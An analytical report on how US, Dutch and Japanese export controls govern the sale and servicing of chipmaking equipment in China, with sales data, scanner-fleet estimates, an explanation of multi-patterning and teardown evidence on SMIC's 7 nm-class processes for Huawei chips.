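The United States had already restricted both models on its own. Its rule set no minimum for American content, so even a small amount brought a scanner under US control. But the rule did not apply if the exporting country had its own controls on the machine. Dutch controls took effect on 7 September 2024, according to Bits&Chips' *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*. ASML then had to apply to the Dutch government for export licenses, instead of to the US government, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

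The Dutch extension was thus partly a tightening of the rules and partly a way for the Dutch government to regain control of its own licensing. It may have made little practical difference for new machines, but it also brought the servicing of two widely used models already in China into the Dutch system.

The foreign ministry said a few days later that the licensing system covers servicing, including "parts, software and technology developed specially for this equipment". ASML therefore needs a licence to send a specially developed part or a software update for a covered scanner, even if it sold the scanner years before the controls existed.

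The ministry's explanation doesn't mention labour on its own. An engineer probably doesn't need a Dutch licence to clean a nozzle or change a standard filter if the job involves no controlled software or know-how, but many harder repairs involve one or the other. The government doesn't publish the terms of ASML's licences, so outsiders can't tell exactly which jobs need a licence or whether the government treats SMIC's advanced fabs differently from other customers.

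### Washington's attempt to stop the servicing

By then, the United States had been trying for months to stop some of this work. On 27 March 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told reporters that the US wanted allies to end certain repairs under contracts that Chinese customers had signed before the latest controls. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Pushing Allies to Stop Servicing Advanced Chip Tools in China*, he saw "no point" in restricting routine servicing that Chinese fabs could do themselves. BIS was instead pushing allies to stop servicing "key components", which he declined to name.

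Estevez was also unsure how far allied governments could go under their own laws. When asked whether the Netherlands had the legal authority to impose such limits, he said the governments were working through that question, but he predicted success.

Early that April, a US delegation including Estevez was preparing to travel to the Netherlands. Washington had also asked Japan in March to widen its equipment controls, according to *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024).

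By late August the US seemed to have won. Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Dutch government would not renew ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion scanners in China and supply spare parts when they expired at the end of the year. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) described this as The Hague caving in to diplomatic pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* reported that the US had threatened to use the FDPR if the Dutch did not cooperate, and warned that SMIC might lose the ability to make 7 nm and 5 nm chips.

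The September announcement was milder. The Dutch government added the 1970i and 1980i to its list, and on 10 September the foreign ministry indicated that it planned no additional restrictions on servicing. In December the US published its new rules, which exempted the Netherlands. This looks like a bargain in which the Dutch tightened their own controls and Washington refrained from overriding them, but neither government has described it as one.

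There appears to be no public record of what happened to the licences at the end of 2024. ASML was still servicing machines in China in late 2025, and its chief executive spoke in November 2026 as if it still was. So if the government did let the licences lapse, it must have granted others or allowed much of the work without a licence. The Dutch may have refused licences for the most sensitive parts and upgrades while approving the rest. That would fit the report that ASML is allowed to do basic maintenance but not upgrades that materially improve performance, and it would give Estevez some of what he wanted.

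### The Japanese rules

Japan has required export licences for 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment since July 2023. These include machines for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). Japan's list covers much more of the chipmaking process than the Dutch one, reflecting the range of machines Japan makes.

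Japan's controls formally apply to every destination, but exporters can use simpler procedures for several dozen friendly countries, while a sale to China needs an individual licence. In 2024 Japan added a few more items, including certain scanning electron microscopes and technology for making gate-all-around transistors, which succeed the transistor design SMIC uses at 7 nm.

It is harder to tell whether Japan's controls cover servicing, because Japan has made no public statement as clear as the Dutch foreign ministry's. Japanese export law controls both goods and technology, so a listed spare part, or technical data that an engineer passes to a customer, could require a licence. But ChinaTalk's account and Chris McGuire's testimony to Congress both indicate that Japanese rules allow servicing.

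One likely reason is that a government that allows the sale of a machine normally expects someone to maintain it, a principle that export control systems commonly share. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states including Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, exempts the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair goods that a government has approved for export or does not control. Japan could apply a stricter standard to the 23 items, because it controls them in addition to those on the Wassenaar list.

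Tokyo Electron most likely needs a Japanese licence for some parts and technical data but not for routine repairs. This conclusion is based on how the law generally works and on accounts from people who follow the trade, and a published statement from the Japanese government could easily change it.

### Three repairs in one fab

Suppose three machines break down in a building where SMIC makes 7 nm chips, and the building's owner is on the Entity List. The machines are a Lam etcher from the United States, an ASML NXT:1980i scanner and a Tokyo Electron coater/developer. SMIC calls all three makers.

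Lam can do almost nothing without a licence from BIS. It needs one to send any American part because of where the part is going. It also needs one to share American repair technology that isn't already public, so even helping SMIC's technicians over a video link is risky. As a US company, Lam also needs a licence to supply a foreign-made part to an advanced fab. If the same etcher were in an SMIC building that made only 28 nm chips, Lam would still need a licence to send American parts because SMIC is a listed company, but BIS might well grant it.

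ASML can send an engineer of any nationality to examine the scanner. If the engineer finds dirt on the nozzle and cleans it, the job probably needs no licence. A new wafer stage from the Netherlands needs a Dutch licence because ASML makes it specially for the scanner, but it normally needs no American licence because of the December 2024 exemption. If the Dutch government approves, ASML can send the stage and fit it.

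US controls restrict the repair if the fault is in the laser. A discharge chamber made by Cymer in San Diego remains an American product even when ASML ships it from the Netherlands, so sending it to this building requires a US licence that BIS would normally refuse. Cymer cannot send a team to do the work either. Although it belongs to a Dutch group, Cymer is an American company, and the exclusion for American employees of foreign firms does not cover companies.

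The same chamber may have reached China lawfully inside the scanner. US rules generally treat a foreign-made machine as foreign if controlled American content makes up no more than a certain share of its value. For China the limit is ordinarily 25%, although stricter limits apply to some chipmaking equipment. Once ASML had built the laser into a scanner costing tens of millions of dollars, the laser counted as a small part of a Dutch product, but a chamber sent as a spare part has to qualify on its own. That would explain why Peter Wennink ruled out US content in repairs to restricted machines.

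SMIC would be more likely to get a replacement chamber if the scanner's laser were made by Gigaphoton. The chamber would then come from Japan, which is also exempt from the December 2024 rules, and Japanese law would decide whether it needed a licence. It may therefore be lawful to supply a chamber for one scanner but not for another of the same model in the same fab, because different companies made their lasers.

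Tokyo Electron probably has the easiest job. It can send an engineer to realign the coater's robot arm or replace a Japanese-made pump, and it needs a licence only if Japan controls the part or technology involved. An American-made flow controller would make the US rule relevant again. Tokyo Electron could look for a Japanese substitute, which is easier to find for a flow controller than for a laser, but it would have to check that the substitute delivered the resist in exactly the same way.

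All of this assumes that the machines reached the building lawfully. BIS's December 2024 guidance tells exporters to investigate if a machine's licence history is uncertain, or if someone other than its maker has altered the machine for more advanced production. It also tells them to be suspicious when a new customer asks for service that the supplier designed for a company now on the Entity List. A toolmaker that proceeds without resolving these doubts risks breaking US law. The checks matter most for used machines, because the owner asking for a repair may not be the original buyer.

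### The complaint of unequal treatment

The example shows that American toolmakers object because SMIC can keep buying from a supplier that will still be able to repair its machines. SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that the American companies had complained early on that the rules would send business to foreign rivals and make the controls less effective. It also reported that ASML stressed the "limited US technology" in its scanners despite relying on Cymer.

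The US chip industry also argues that lost sales weaken American research. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024) told BIS that China accounted for 35% of US chip sales in 2022 and was the largest market for chipmaking equipment. The chip figure covers far more than the equipment makers, so it doesn't measure what they lose because they can't service advanced fabs. But the complaint about unequal treatment is sound, because the fab makes the same chips whether Lam or Tokyo Electron repairs the etcher.

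BIS has made some allowance for this. If a foreign-made item not subject to the licence requirement performs the same function as the American one, BIS drops the presumption of denial and decides case by case. This might help Lam sell an etcher that competes with a Japanese model. It is less likely to help with repairs, because a Tokyo Electron part won't usually fit a Lam machine.

The Dutch government accepts that some of ASML's machines pose a security risk, but it rejects American control over Dutch exports. When it added the 1970i and 1980i to its export controls in 2024, the trade minister, Reinette Klever, said that technological developments had made exporting them riskier. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing in November 2026 that the Netherlands must make its own decisions, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*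 (2026). The outlet belongs to the Chinese state and has an interest in the dispute, but the Dutch have taken a consistent position elsewhere. The government told Politico that month that US reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). It was objecting to the MATCH Act, a pending US bill that would bar ASML from selling or servicing machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

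ASML's Christophe Fouquet went further than the government, saying in September 2024 that economic motives were increasingly behind the American demands. ASML earns money from the servicing, so his view is hardly neutral, but the American toolmakers' lobbying gives it some support.

Japan has been more careful to avoid singling out China. When it announced the 23 items in 2023, the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the aim was to prevent military use and that Japan had no particular country in mind. Japan also has reason to fear retaliation. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic consequences if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota was reportedly worried about losing access to critical minerals.

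Governments could equalize the rules by tightening Dutch and Japanese controls or loosening American ones. American toolmakers would gain more from looser rules. TrendForce concluded that tighter controls abroad would narrow their disadvantage but not bring back growth in their Chinese business.

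## What the toolmakers have sold to China

How much servicing China needs depends on how many machines its fabs have bought. The fullest account of those purchases is an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The committee spent 11 months investigating the five largest toolmakers outside China.

The committee asked ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for their sales figures, and all five cooperated. The data cover fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The committee showed each company the findings that concerned it and took some of the comments into account, but it assumed the figures were accurate. Tokyo Electron's fiscal 2024 ended in March 2024, nine months before ASML's, so the totals for "2024" mix sales from different periods.

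Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' machines and services in fiscal 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of the companies' combined revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. The share was highest at Tokyo Electron (44%), followed by Lam (42%), KLA (41%), and ASML and Applied Materials (36% each), according to the committee's press release, *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025).

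State-owned companies accounted for all of the growth in sales to China. Their equipment purchases rose by $16.7 billion, from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. Total sales to China rose by only about $15 billion, so sales to other Chinese customers must have fallen slightly.

The committee did not look for illegal sales and alleged none. Each toolmaker told the committee that it complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. Some also said the increase occurred because customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, which freed machines for Chinese customers who had placed orders in 2021 and 2022.

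ASML had already said much the same in public. In October 2023 its chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company had delivered well under half of what Chinese customers had ordered over the previous two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* (2023). China's share of ASML's machine sales had just jumped from 24% to 46% in a single quarter. The backlog explains 2023 fairly well. It explains 2024 less well, because by then the oldest orders were three years old and China's share of ASML's shipments was still rising:

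| China's share of the machines ASML sold | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry scanners (no water under the lens) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China's share of ASML's revenue was much lower than its share of the machines ASML sold, because EUV scanners are by far the most expensive and none went to China.

### Sales to restricted companies

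The committee found that in 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion worth of equipment to Chinese companies that the US government had already restricted. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion worth, and the three American toolmakers together sold them $786 million worth. This is the committee's most important finding for the dispute over unequal rules.

These amounts are easier to compare as shares of each seller's business in China. The China totals in the table are estimates based on the committee's percentages and exchange rates, and on ASML's 2024 sales in China, which Fudzilla (2025) reported as €10.2 billion.

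| Seller, fiscal 2024 | Sales to China | Sales to companies already restricted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | $11.6 billion | $2.98 billion | 26% |
| Tokyo Electron | $5.8 billion | $1.23 billion | 21% |
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA | $20.6 billion | $0.79 billion | 4% |

The gap was widening. Between 2022 and 2024 the American companies' sales to restricted customers fell by 56%, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. (A footnote in the committee's report describes the American sales as roughly steady, but they fell from 3.4% to 1.5% of the companies' revenue, which fits the 56%.)

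The committee uses "restricted" for any company on the Entity List, on a Treasury list that limits investment, or on a Defense Department list of companies linked to China's military, and for those companies' known affiliates. Only the Entity List is an export control. The memory chipmaker CXMT, for example, was on the Defense Department's list but not the Entity List.

The gap almost disappears if the count also includes companies that the United States restricted later. Counted this way, restricted customers provided 20% of 2024 worldwide revenue for two of the American toolmakers and 19% for ASML and Tokyo Electron combined. American companies were selling just as heavily to the fabs that worried Washington, but mostly before those fabs were restricted.

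Lam is the clearest example. From 2023 to 2024, its sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million. Its sales to all companies under restrictions by February 2025, including the earlier ones, rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suggested that Lam "may have shifted" sales to substitutes for its old customers. But the figures would look the same if new fabs had simply started buying, and they don't show what Lam knew about those fabs.

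### How machines reach restricted fabs

Export controls on named companies work only if buyers keep their machines and the government has named every relevant company. CNAS pointed out that most Chinese companies could freely buy the less advanced immersion scanners, and a barred company could still use machines it already had or illegally obtain others from companies not covered by the controls.

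A chipmaker can also have an unrestricted sister company. The committee describes CXMT and another memory company, CXJD, as having the same ultimate owner and supporting each other's work. Four of the five toolmakers sold to CXMT, which was restricted, and all five sold to CXJD, which was not.

SMIC could also have moved scanners between its own fabs, without involving a sister company. For a time, the US licence requirement for the NXT:1980i scanner covered only certain advanced fabs, including SMIC South in Shanghai, where SMIC makes 7 nm chips. SMIC's older fabs could buy the same model for 28 nm chips. Once a scanner was in China, the obstacle to using it for 7 nm was mainly legal, since the machine can do both. The opportunity is well documented, but no public source appears to trace a particular scanner from one of SMIC's older fabs to SMIC South.

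SMIC South also gets foreign equipment directly. McGuire (2025) testified to Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that the Netherlands and Japan bar some advanced machines from such fabs but not all ordinary ones. McGuire, who helped develop US export controls while in government, said that continued allied sales and maintenance had helped SMIC South expand its capacity and improve its yields.

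The best-documented SMIC case involves American licences. Between January 2021 and late 2024, two unnamed toolmakers applied for 262 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 149, denied 27 and returned 45 without a decision. The other 41 were still pending when the committee looked. The committee thought the approved goods were very likely not for advanced production, although the data did not identify them. SMIC still got a good deal of American equipment for its older fabs despite being on the Entity List.

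### Buying ahead of the controls

China's chipmakers were already buying heavily before the 2022 controls. They spent almost $32 billion on foreign tools in 2020, a fifth more than in 2019, according to an article reproduced on SemiWiki. The article also quotes Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as saying in October 2023 that China had decided to buy all the equipment it could for as long as it could.

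The allies gave China time to stockpile equipment. The Dutch controls on the newer immersion scanners came almost a year after the American controls of October 2022, and the Dutch controls on the NXT:1980i came a year after that. AEI calls this period a two-year window for stockpiling.

Between 2023 and 2024, Chinese orders for the restricted NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero and orders for the 1980i nearly tripled. The committee took this as a sign that China was stockpiling machines just below the legal limit. Some of the increase was probably substitution, because a fab that wanted an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips could no longer buy a newer model. But substitution alone would have kept total orders roughly level, and China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 45% to 70%.

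AEI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners for $5–7 billion in 2024, 70% of the 129 that ASML sold worldwide. It is unclear how many of them are in storage. Gerke reported in *China hortet ASML-Technik* that the hoarded machines should be enough for several years of expansion, and WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) described a stock of hundreds of ASML machines. But SMIC's fabs were running almost at full capacity in 2026, which suggests that SMIC is using most of its machines.

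A scanner in storage depends on ASML even more than one in production, because someone still has to install it, align it and match it to the fab's other scanners before it can print anything. A stockpile is therefore much less useful to China if ASML's engineers can't come.

### How many scanners China has

Two very different numbers circulate for ASML's machines in China, about 1,400 and about 340 to 350. They count different things.

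Shen Bo, ASML's China president, said in November 2023 that the company's total in the country would reach almost 1,400 lithography and metrology machines by the end of the year, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). Metrology machines measure wafers. The total also includes dry scanners and older models, since ASML delivered its first machine to China in 1988. Some news reports wrongly said that China would have 600 of ASML's DUV machines by 2025. ASML told Tom's Hardware that this was a mistranslation of its target of producing 600 machines a year worldwide.

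The figure of 1,400 is also out of date. ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024, and China's 59% share comes to about 247. Unless Chinese fabs have retired many old machines, the total passed 1,600 by the end of that year.

The smaller number, about 350, is an estimate of immersion scanners alone, the type SMIC needs for 7 nm chips. It appears in the 2026 essay by @lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous lithography specialist. AEI says only "several hundred". Since nobody can check an anonymous author's credentials, the estimate is worth testing against sales.

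AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* counts about 180 DUV machines imported into China between 2021 and 2024. These must be immersion scanners, because China bought more than 180 DUV machines of all types in 2024 alone. ASML sold 131 immersion scanners worldwide in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If China bought 50% to 70% of those, it added roughly 65 to 90, for a total of 245 to 270 since 2021. A fleet of 350 would require another 80 to 105 scanners from before 2021 or from 2026.

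That is plausible, since Chinese chipmakers had been buying immersion scanners for years before 2021. The calculation depends on a guess about 2025 and doesn't account for scanners that fabs have scrapped or taken apart, so the true number could easily be 300 or 400, but it is very unlikely to be 1,400.

Public counts of Tokyo Electron's machines in China are harder to find. China imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking equipment from Japan between 2020 and 2025, compared with about $35 billion from the Netherlands, according to the website index.vn. The Japanese total includes equipment from other suppliers, such as Screen and Ebara.

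### SMIC's own share

SMIC has been an ASML customer for almost as long as it has existed. ASML (2002) announced that SMIC had ordered scanners to begin equipping two fabs in Shanghai and had already installed the first of them.

The committee's report does not give sales by customer, so outsiders can only estimate SMIC's share of the Chinese fleet. The best available starting point is SemiAnalysis's early 2023 figure of more than a hundred DUV machines. If all of those were immersion scanners and SMIC has kept them, it has roughly 30% of a fleet of 350. Some were probably dry scanners, which would lower the share, but SMIC has bought more machines since then, which would raise it.

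SMIC also faces strong competition for scanners from other Chinese chipmakers. Like SMIC's Beijing company, the memory chipmaker YMTC and three companies that the committee links to Huawei (SwaySure, SiEn and Pengxinxu) were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. Memory chips need immersion scanners too, so the 350 scanners can't all be counted as capacity for Huawei's processors, and a ban on servicing could also affect other chipmakers.

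### Sales in 2025 and 2026

ASML expected its Chinese business to shrink after 2024. In December of that year it forecast that China would provide about a fifth of its sales in 2025, according to Fortune (2024). The actual share was 33%, according to Tom's Hardware.

It is not always clear whether such percentages refer to all of ASML's revenue or only to machine sales. ASML took in roughly €24 billion from machines in 2025 and €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades, so a third could mean either about €8 billion or nearly €11 billion. Even the lower figure would be more than the €7.2 billion ASML earned in China in 2023.

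China's share fell in 2026, to about 14% in the second quarter and roughly 16% for the first half, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The share fell partly because demand for AI chips has increased sales of EUV scanners, which China can't buy. But sales to China also fell in absolute terms, to at most €1.3 billion in the second quarter (14% of €9.3 billion in revenue), about half the quarterly average in 2024.

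Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* that ASML still expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 sales. That would require a share well above 20% in the second half. Zhang also reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called Chinese demand strong and expected new fabs to support it in 2027 and beyond.

ASML's servicing and upgrade business has kept growing. It brought in €2.8 billion worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, or 30% of revenue, compared with about a quarter of revenue in 2025. If China accounted for only a tenth of servicing and upgrade revenue in 2025, the work there would have been worth about €800 million that year.

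ASML has also been adding staff in China. It had about 500 employees there in early 2018 and expected more than 1,600 by the end of 2023. In 2026 it planned to recruit about 300 more, including customer service and installation engineers (Liu, 2026, *ASML to Add 300 Staff in China This Year*). ASML would be unlikely to hire these people if it expected to stop installing and repairing machines in China soon.

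According to the committee's partial data for early 2025, Tokyo Electron's and ASML's combined sales to restricted companies were running below the 2024 level but above the 2022 level. The committee could not tell whether the companies had cut back or only postponed deliveries. Applied Materials, which competes with Tokyo Electron in several types of machine, had sales of $8.53 billion in China in fiscal 2025, or 30% of its total, down from 37% the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. The industry association SEMI nevertheless expects China to remain the world's largest equipment market through 2028.

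### The suspected EUV machine

All of these sales figures are based on the assumption that ASML has delivered no EUV scanners to China. In June 2026, however, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had confronted ASML with concerns that one might have reached China in violation of export restrictions (Chen 2026, *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China*).

*How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026, South China Morning Post) reports that ASML categorically denied shipping any EUV system, or any component specifically designed for one, to China. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was among those reportedly concerned about possible shipments. Some industry observers ridiculed the idea that a system had been shipped. An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes, and needs extensive installation, calibration and servicing.

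ASML's denial covers only what ASML shipped, so it doesn't rule out a resale by someone else. But very few chipmakers own EUV scanners, and ASML services them, so ASML would probably notice if one went missing. The new owner would also struggle to make the scanner work without ASML's help.

Parts are much more likely to have reached China than a complete ASML EUV machine. According to the AI Futures Project, a Chinese EUV prototype reportedly uses components from older ASML machines and others that intermediaries bought second-hand from ASML's suppliers. The US government appears to have published no evidence that a complete machine is in China, and based on what is publicly known, there probably isn't one there.

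## What SMIC makes with these machines

An immersion scanner can't print lines closer together than about 71 nm in one exposure. The finest wires in Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC started making in 2025, are 32.5 nm apart. SMIC makes them with multi-patterning, which requires extra machines and ruins more chips.

### How multi-patterning works

The simplest method splits one layer between two masks, each carrying every second line, so each exposure only has to print lines at twice the final spacing. The fab first covers the layer with a hard mask, a tough film that will later act as a stencil. It coats the wafer with photoresist, exposes it through the first mask, develops the resist and etches the lines into the hard mask. Then it strips the resist, applies a fresh coat, exposes it through the second mask so that the new lines fall in the gaps, and etches again. Engineers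 call this litho-etch-litho-etch.

The weakness is that neighbouring lines come from different exposures. If the scanner places the second set of lines 3 nm too far left, the gaps alternate between 3 nm too narrow and 3 nm too wide.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids this by printing the lines only once:

1. The fab deposits a hard mask and, on top of it, a film for temporary lines called mandrels.
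2. It prints and etches the mandrels at a pitch of, say, 80 nm.
3. It deposits a thin, even film over everything, including the sides of the mandrels.
4. It etches straight down. This clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on the sides, as "spacers".
5. It dissolves the mandrels. Two spacers now stand where each mandrel stood, 40 nm apart.
6. It etches the spacer pattern into the hard mask.

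The spacers form closed loops around the mandrels, so the fab needs at least one more exposure to cut them into separate lines.

Quadruple patterning does the same thing twice, using the first set of spacers as the pattern for a second set of mandrels. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, inferred such a sequence from cross-sections of the Kirin 9030 taken at SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory. The fins, the upright ridges of silicon that form the transistors, are about 32 nm apart. The process most likely started with mandrels 128 nm apart, with the spacers halving that distance to 64 nm and then to 32 nm.

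The table gives a simplified count of the steps needed to make a finished hard mask, and real recipes differ. The count assumes one cut for the self-aligned methods and leaves out cleaning and inspection.

| Method | Finest pitch in theory | Exposures | Depositions | Etches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 71 nm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Litho-etch-litho-etch | 36 nm | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Self-aligned double | 36 nm | 2 | 3 | 5 |
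| Self-aligned quadruple | 18 nm | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Quadruple patterning takes twice as many exposures as a single exposure, five times as many depositions and eight times as many etches. Most of the added steps therefore run on the kinds of machine that Tokyo Electron makes and ASML doesn't. Tokyo Electron's coater/developers also handle the resist before and after every exposure. No public source shows which of these steps SMIC runs on Tokyo Electron's machines and which on American ones it bought earlier, but there is some evidence that deposition has held SMIC back. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) found that SMIC overcame a key bottleneck in expanding 7 nm production by acquiring American deposition and other tools, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

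Self-aligned methods reduce the overlay problem but don't remove it, because the cuts still have to be placed accurately. The Kirin 9030's finest wires are 21.5 to 24 nm wide, and their finished dimensions suggest that the gaps between them are only about 10 nm. The edge of a cut has to fall within a gap, so it can be off by roughly 5 nm before it damages a neighbouring wire.

Errors also add up when a fab aligns several exposures separately. Suppose the scanner aligns each one to the same reference marks on the wafer, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1.5 nm. The error of one exposure relative to another then has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1 nm. The chance of an error larger than 5 nm rises from less than 0.1% for a single exposure relative to the marks to 1.8% for one exposure relative to another. If the fab aligns a third exposure to the second instead of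 to the reference marks, the standard deviation of its error relative to the first is 2.6 nm, and the chance of exceeding 5 nm rises above 5%.

Spacers introduce their own error, because a film that is too thick widens the lines and makes the gaps between them uneven.

### What the teardowns have found

SMIC publishes very little about its advanced processes, so most of the public evidence comes from people who buy Huawei's products and take them apart. They photograph the bare chip, slice it and measure the transistors and wires under an electron microscope. A teardown can show which process SMIC used, but not how many wafers it made or how many of the chips on them worked.

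In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian teardown company, reported finding a 7 nm SMIC chip in a Bitcoin mining machine. Mining chips are small and repeat a simple circuit many times, so this was weak evidence that SMIC could make a complicated processor. Stronger evidence came in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC made it on N+2, its second 7 nm process (N refers to SMIC's 14 nm generation). It used N+2 again for the Kirin 9010 and 9020 phone chips and the Kirin X90 laptop processor, which TechInsights described in *Huawei Matebook Fold Uses Kirin X90 Built on SMIC’s 7nm (N+2) Node*.

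The next step was the Kirin 9030, used in the Mate 80 phones of late 2025. Observers had guessed that it was made on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) used measurements of the chip's structures to identify a new process, N+3, which packs transistors more densely than N+2 but falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. TechInsights has since reconstructed the order of the manufacturing steps and the complete set of masks (*HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*). It sells the detailed measurements to subscribers.

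SemiAnalysis has published its own. The table's N+2 figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner give. The patterning of the gates and M3 wires is inferred from their pitch.

| Pitch | N+2 | N+3 | Likely patterning on N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | Double |
| M0, the lowest wires | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | Quadruple |
| M1 | 42 nm | 38 nm | Double |
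| M2 | 42 nm | 40 nm | Double |
| M3 | 44 nm | 44 nm | Double |

The biggest change is in M0, where the wire spacing shrank from 40 nm to 32.5 nm. Double patterning only works down to about 36 nm, so SMIC had to move to quadruple patterning. From M4 upwards the wires are at least 80 nm apart, so a single exposure is enough.

These measurements come from a handful of slices through one chip, which show the finished wires but not the lithography used to print them. The case for quadruple patterning of M0 is still good, because the pitch rules out simpler methods and the wires alternate in width, as expected from quadruple patterning.

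N+3 reaches 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's N6 process. Part of the gain over N+2 comes from layout. SMIC uses only two fins per transistor, and it places the electrical contact directly above the working part of the gate, where it takes no extra room. One type of Huawei processor core, almost unchanged from the Kirin 9020, takes up about 22% less area on N+3.

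SMIC still has some room to increase transistor density. Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible N+4 with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, but M2 would then need quadruple patterning, and M1 probably would too. The extra patterning would make production slower and more expensive, and leave less margin for error.

### The newest chip

The latest teardowns are of the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in October 2026. Kurnal Insights, a chip analysis firm, published photographs of it on 30 September, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). They show two stacked dies of 120.65 mm² each, one holding the computing circuits and the other holding memory. A social media user concluded from the photographs that SMIC made the computing die on N+3 and the memory die on N+2, which is plausible but much weaker evidence than a measurement.

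Huawei calls the design LogicFolding. SemiAnalysis describes it as splitting a single block of logic across two dies, so that signals travel a short way up or down instead of a long way sideways. The Kirin 9050 Pro seems to split less of its logic this way. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) reports that a teardown found mostly cache and input/output circuits on the lower die. The headline *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) compares the chip's design to AMD's technique for stacking cache on processors.

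Huawei claims a 55% rise in transistor density at the same process node, according to Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*. By the company's own count, density went from about 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. This counts both layers over the area of one. Divide by two and each layer averages 119 million, which is less than in the previous chip. (Huawei's figures are also higher than SemiAnalysis's for the same process, so the two must be counting differently.)

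The design may well make a better phone chip, but it isn't evidence that SMIC can print finer features than it could in 2025. It also uses more of SMIC's output, because its two dies total 241 mm², compared with about 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030.

### Who made the AI chips

The evidence that SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators is much less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared photographs of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made, with the later 910B, "allegedly manufactured by SMIC". The 910B had fewer cores and a noticeably different layout. But Notebookcheck reports that TechInsights opened the Ascend 910C, which combines two of these large dies in one package, and found that TSMC had made them.

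Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those shipments would have needed a little over 2 million dies, so TSMC's dies could have covered all of them, although SMIC did supply some. Counts of Ascend chips from those two years are therefore close to useless as a measure of what SMIC can make.

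That changed in 2026 with the Ascend 950. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI computing, expects the chip to depend much more heavily on SMIC, which makes the chip's dies on its N+3 process.

### How many wafers

SMIC doesn't publish its capacity at 7 nm. The available figures are forecasts, targets and estimates from unnamed sources, and they don't agree.

| Source | Wafers a month | What the figure is |
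|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | A forecast for 7 nm and below, described as conservative |
| CSIS | 50,000 by the end of 2025 | SMIC's target for 7 nm, from industry sources |
| Tom's Hardware | 100,000 after a fivefold rise in two years | SMIC's goal for 7 nm and 5 nm |
| Tom's Hardware | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 | An estimate for everything at 22 nm and below |

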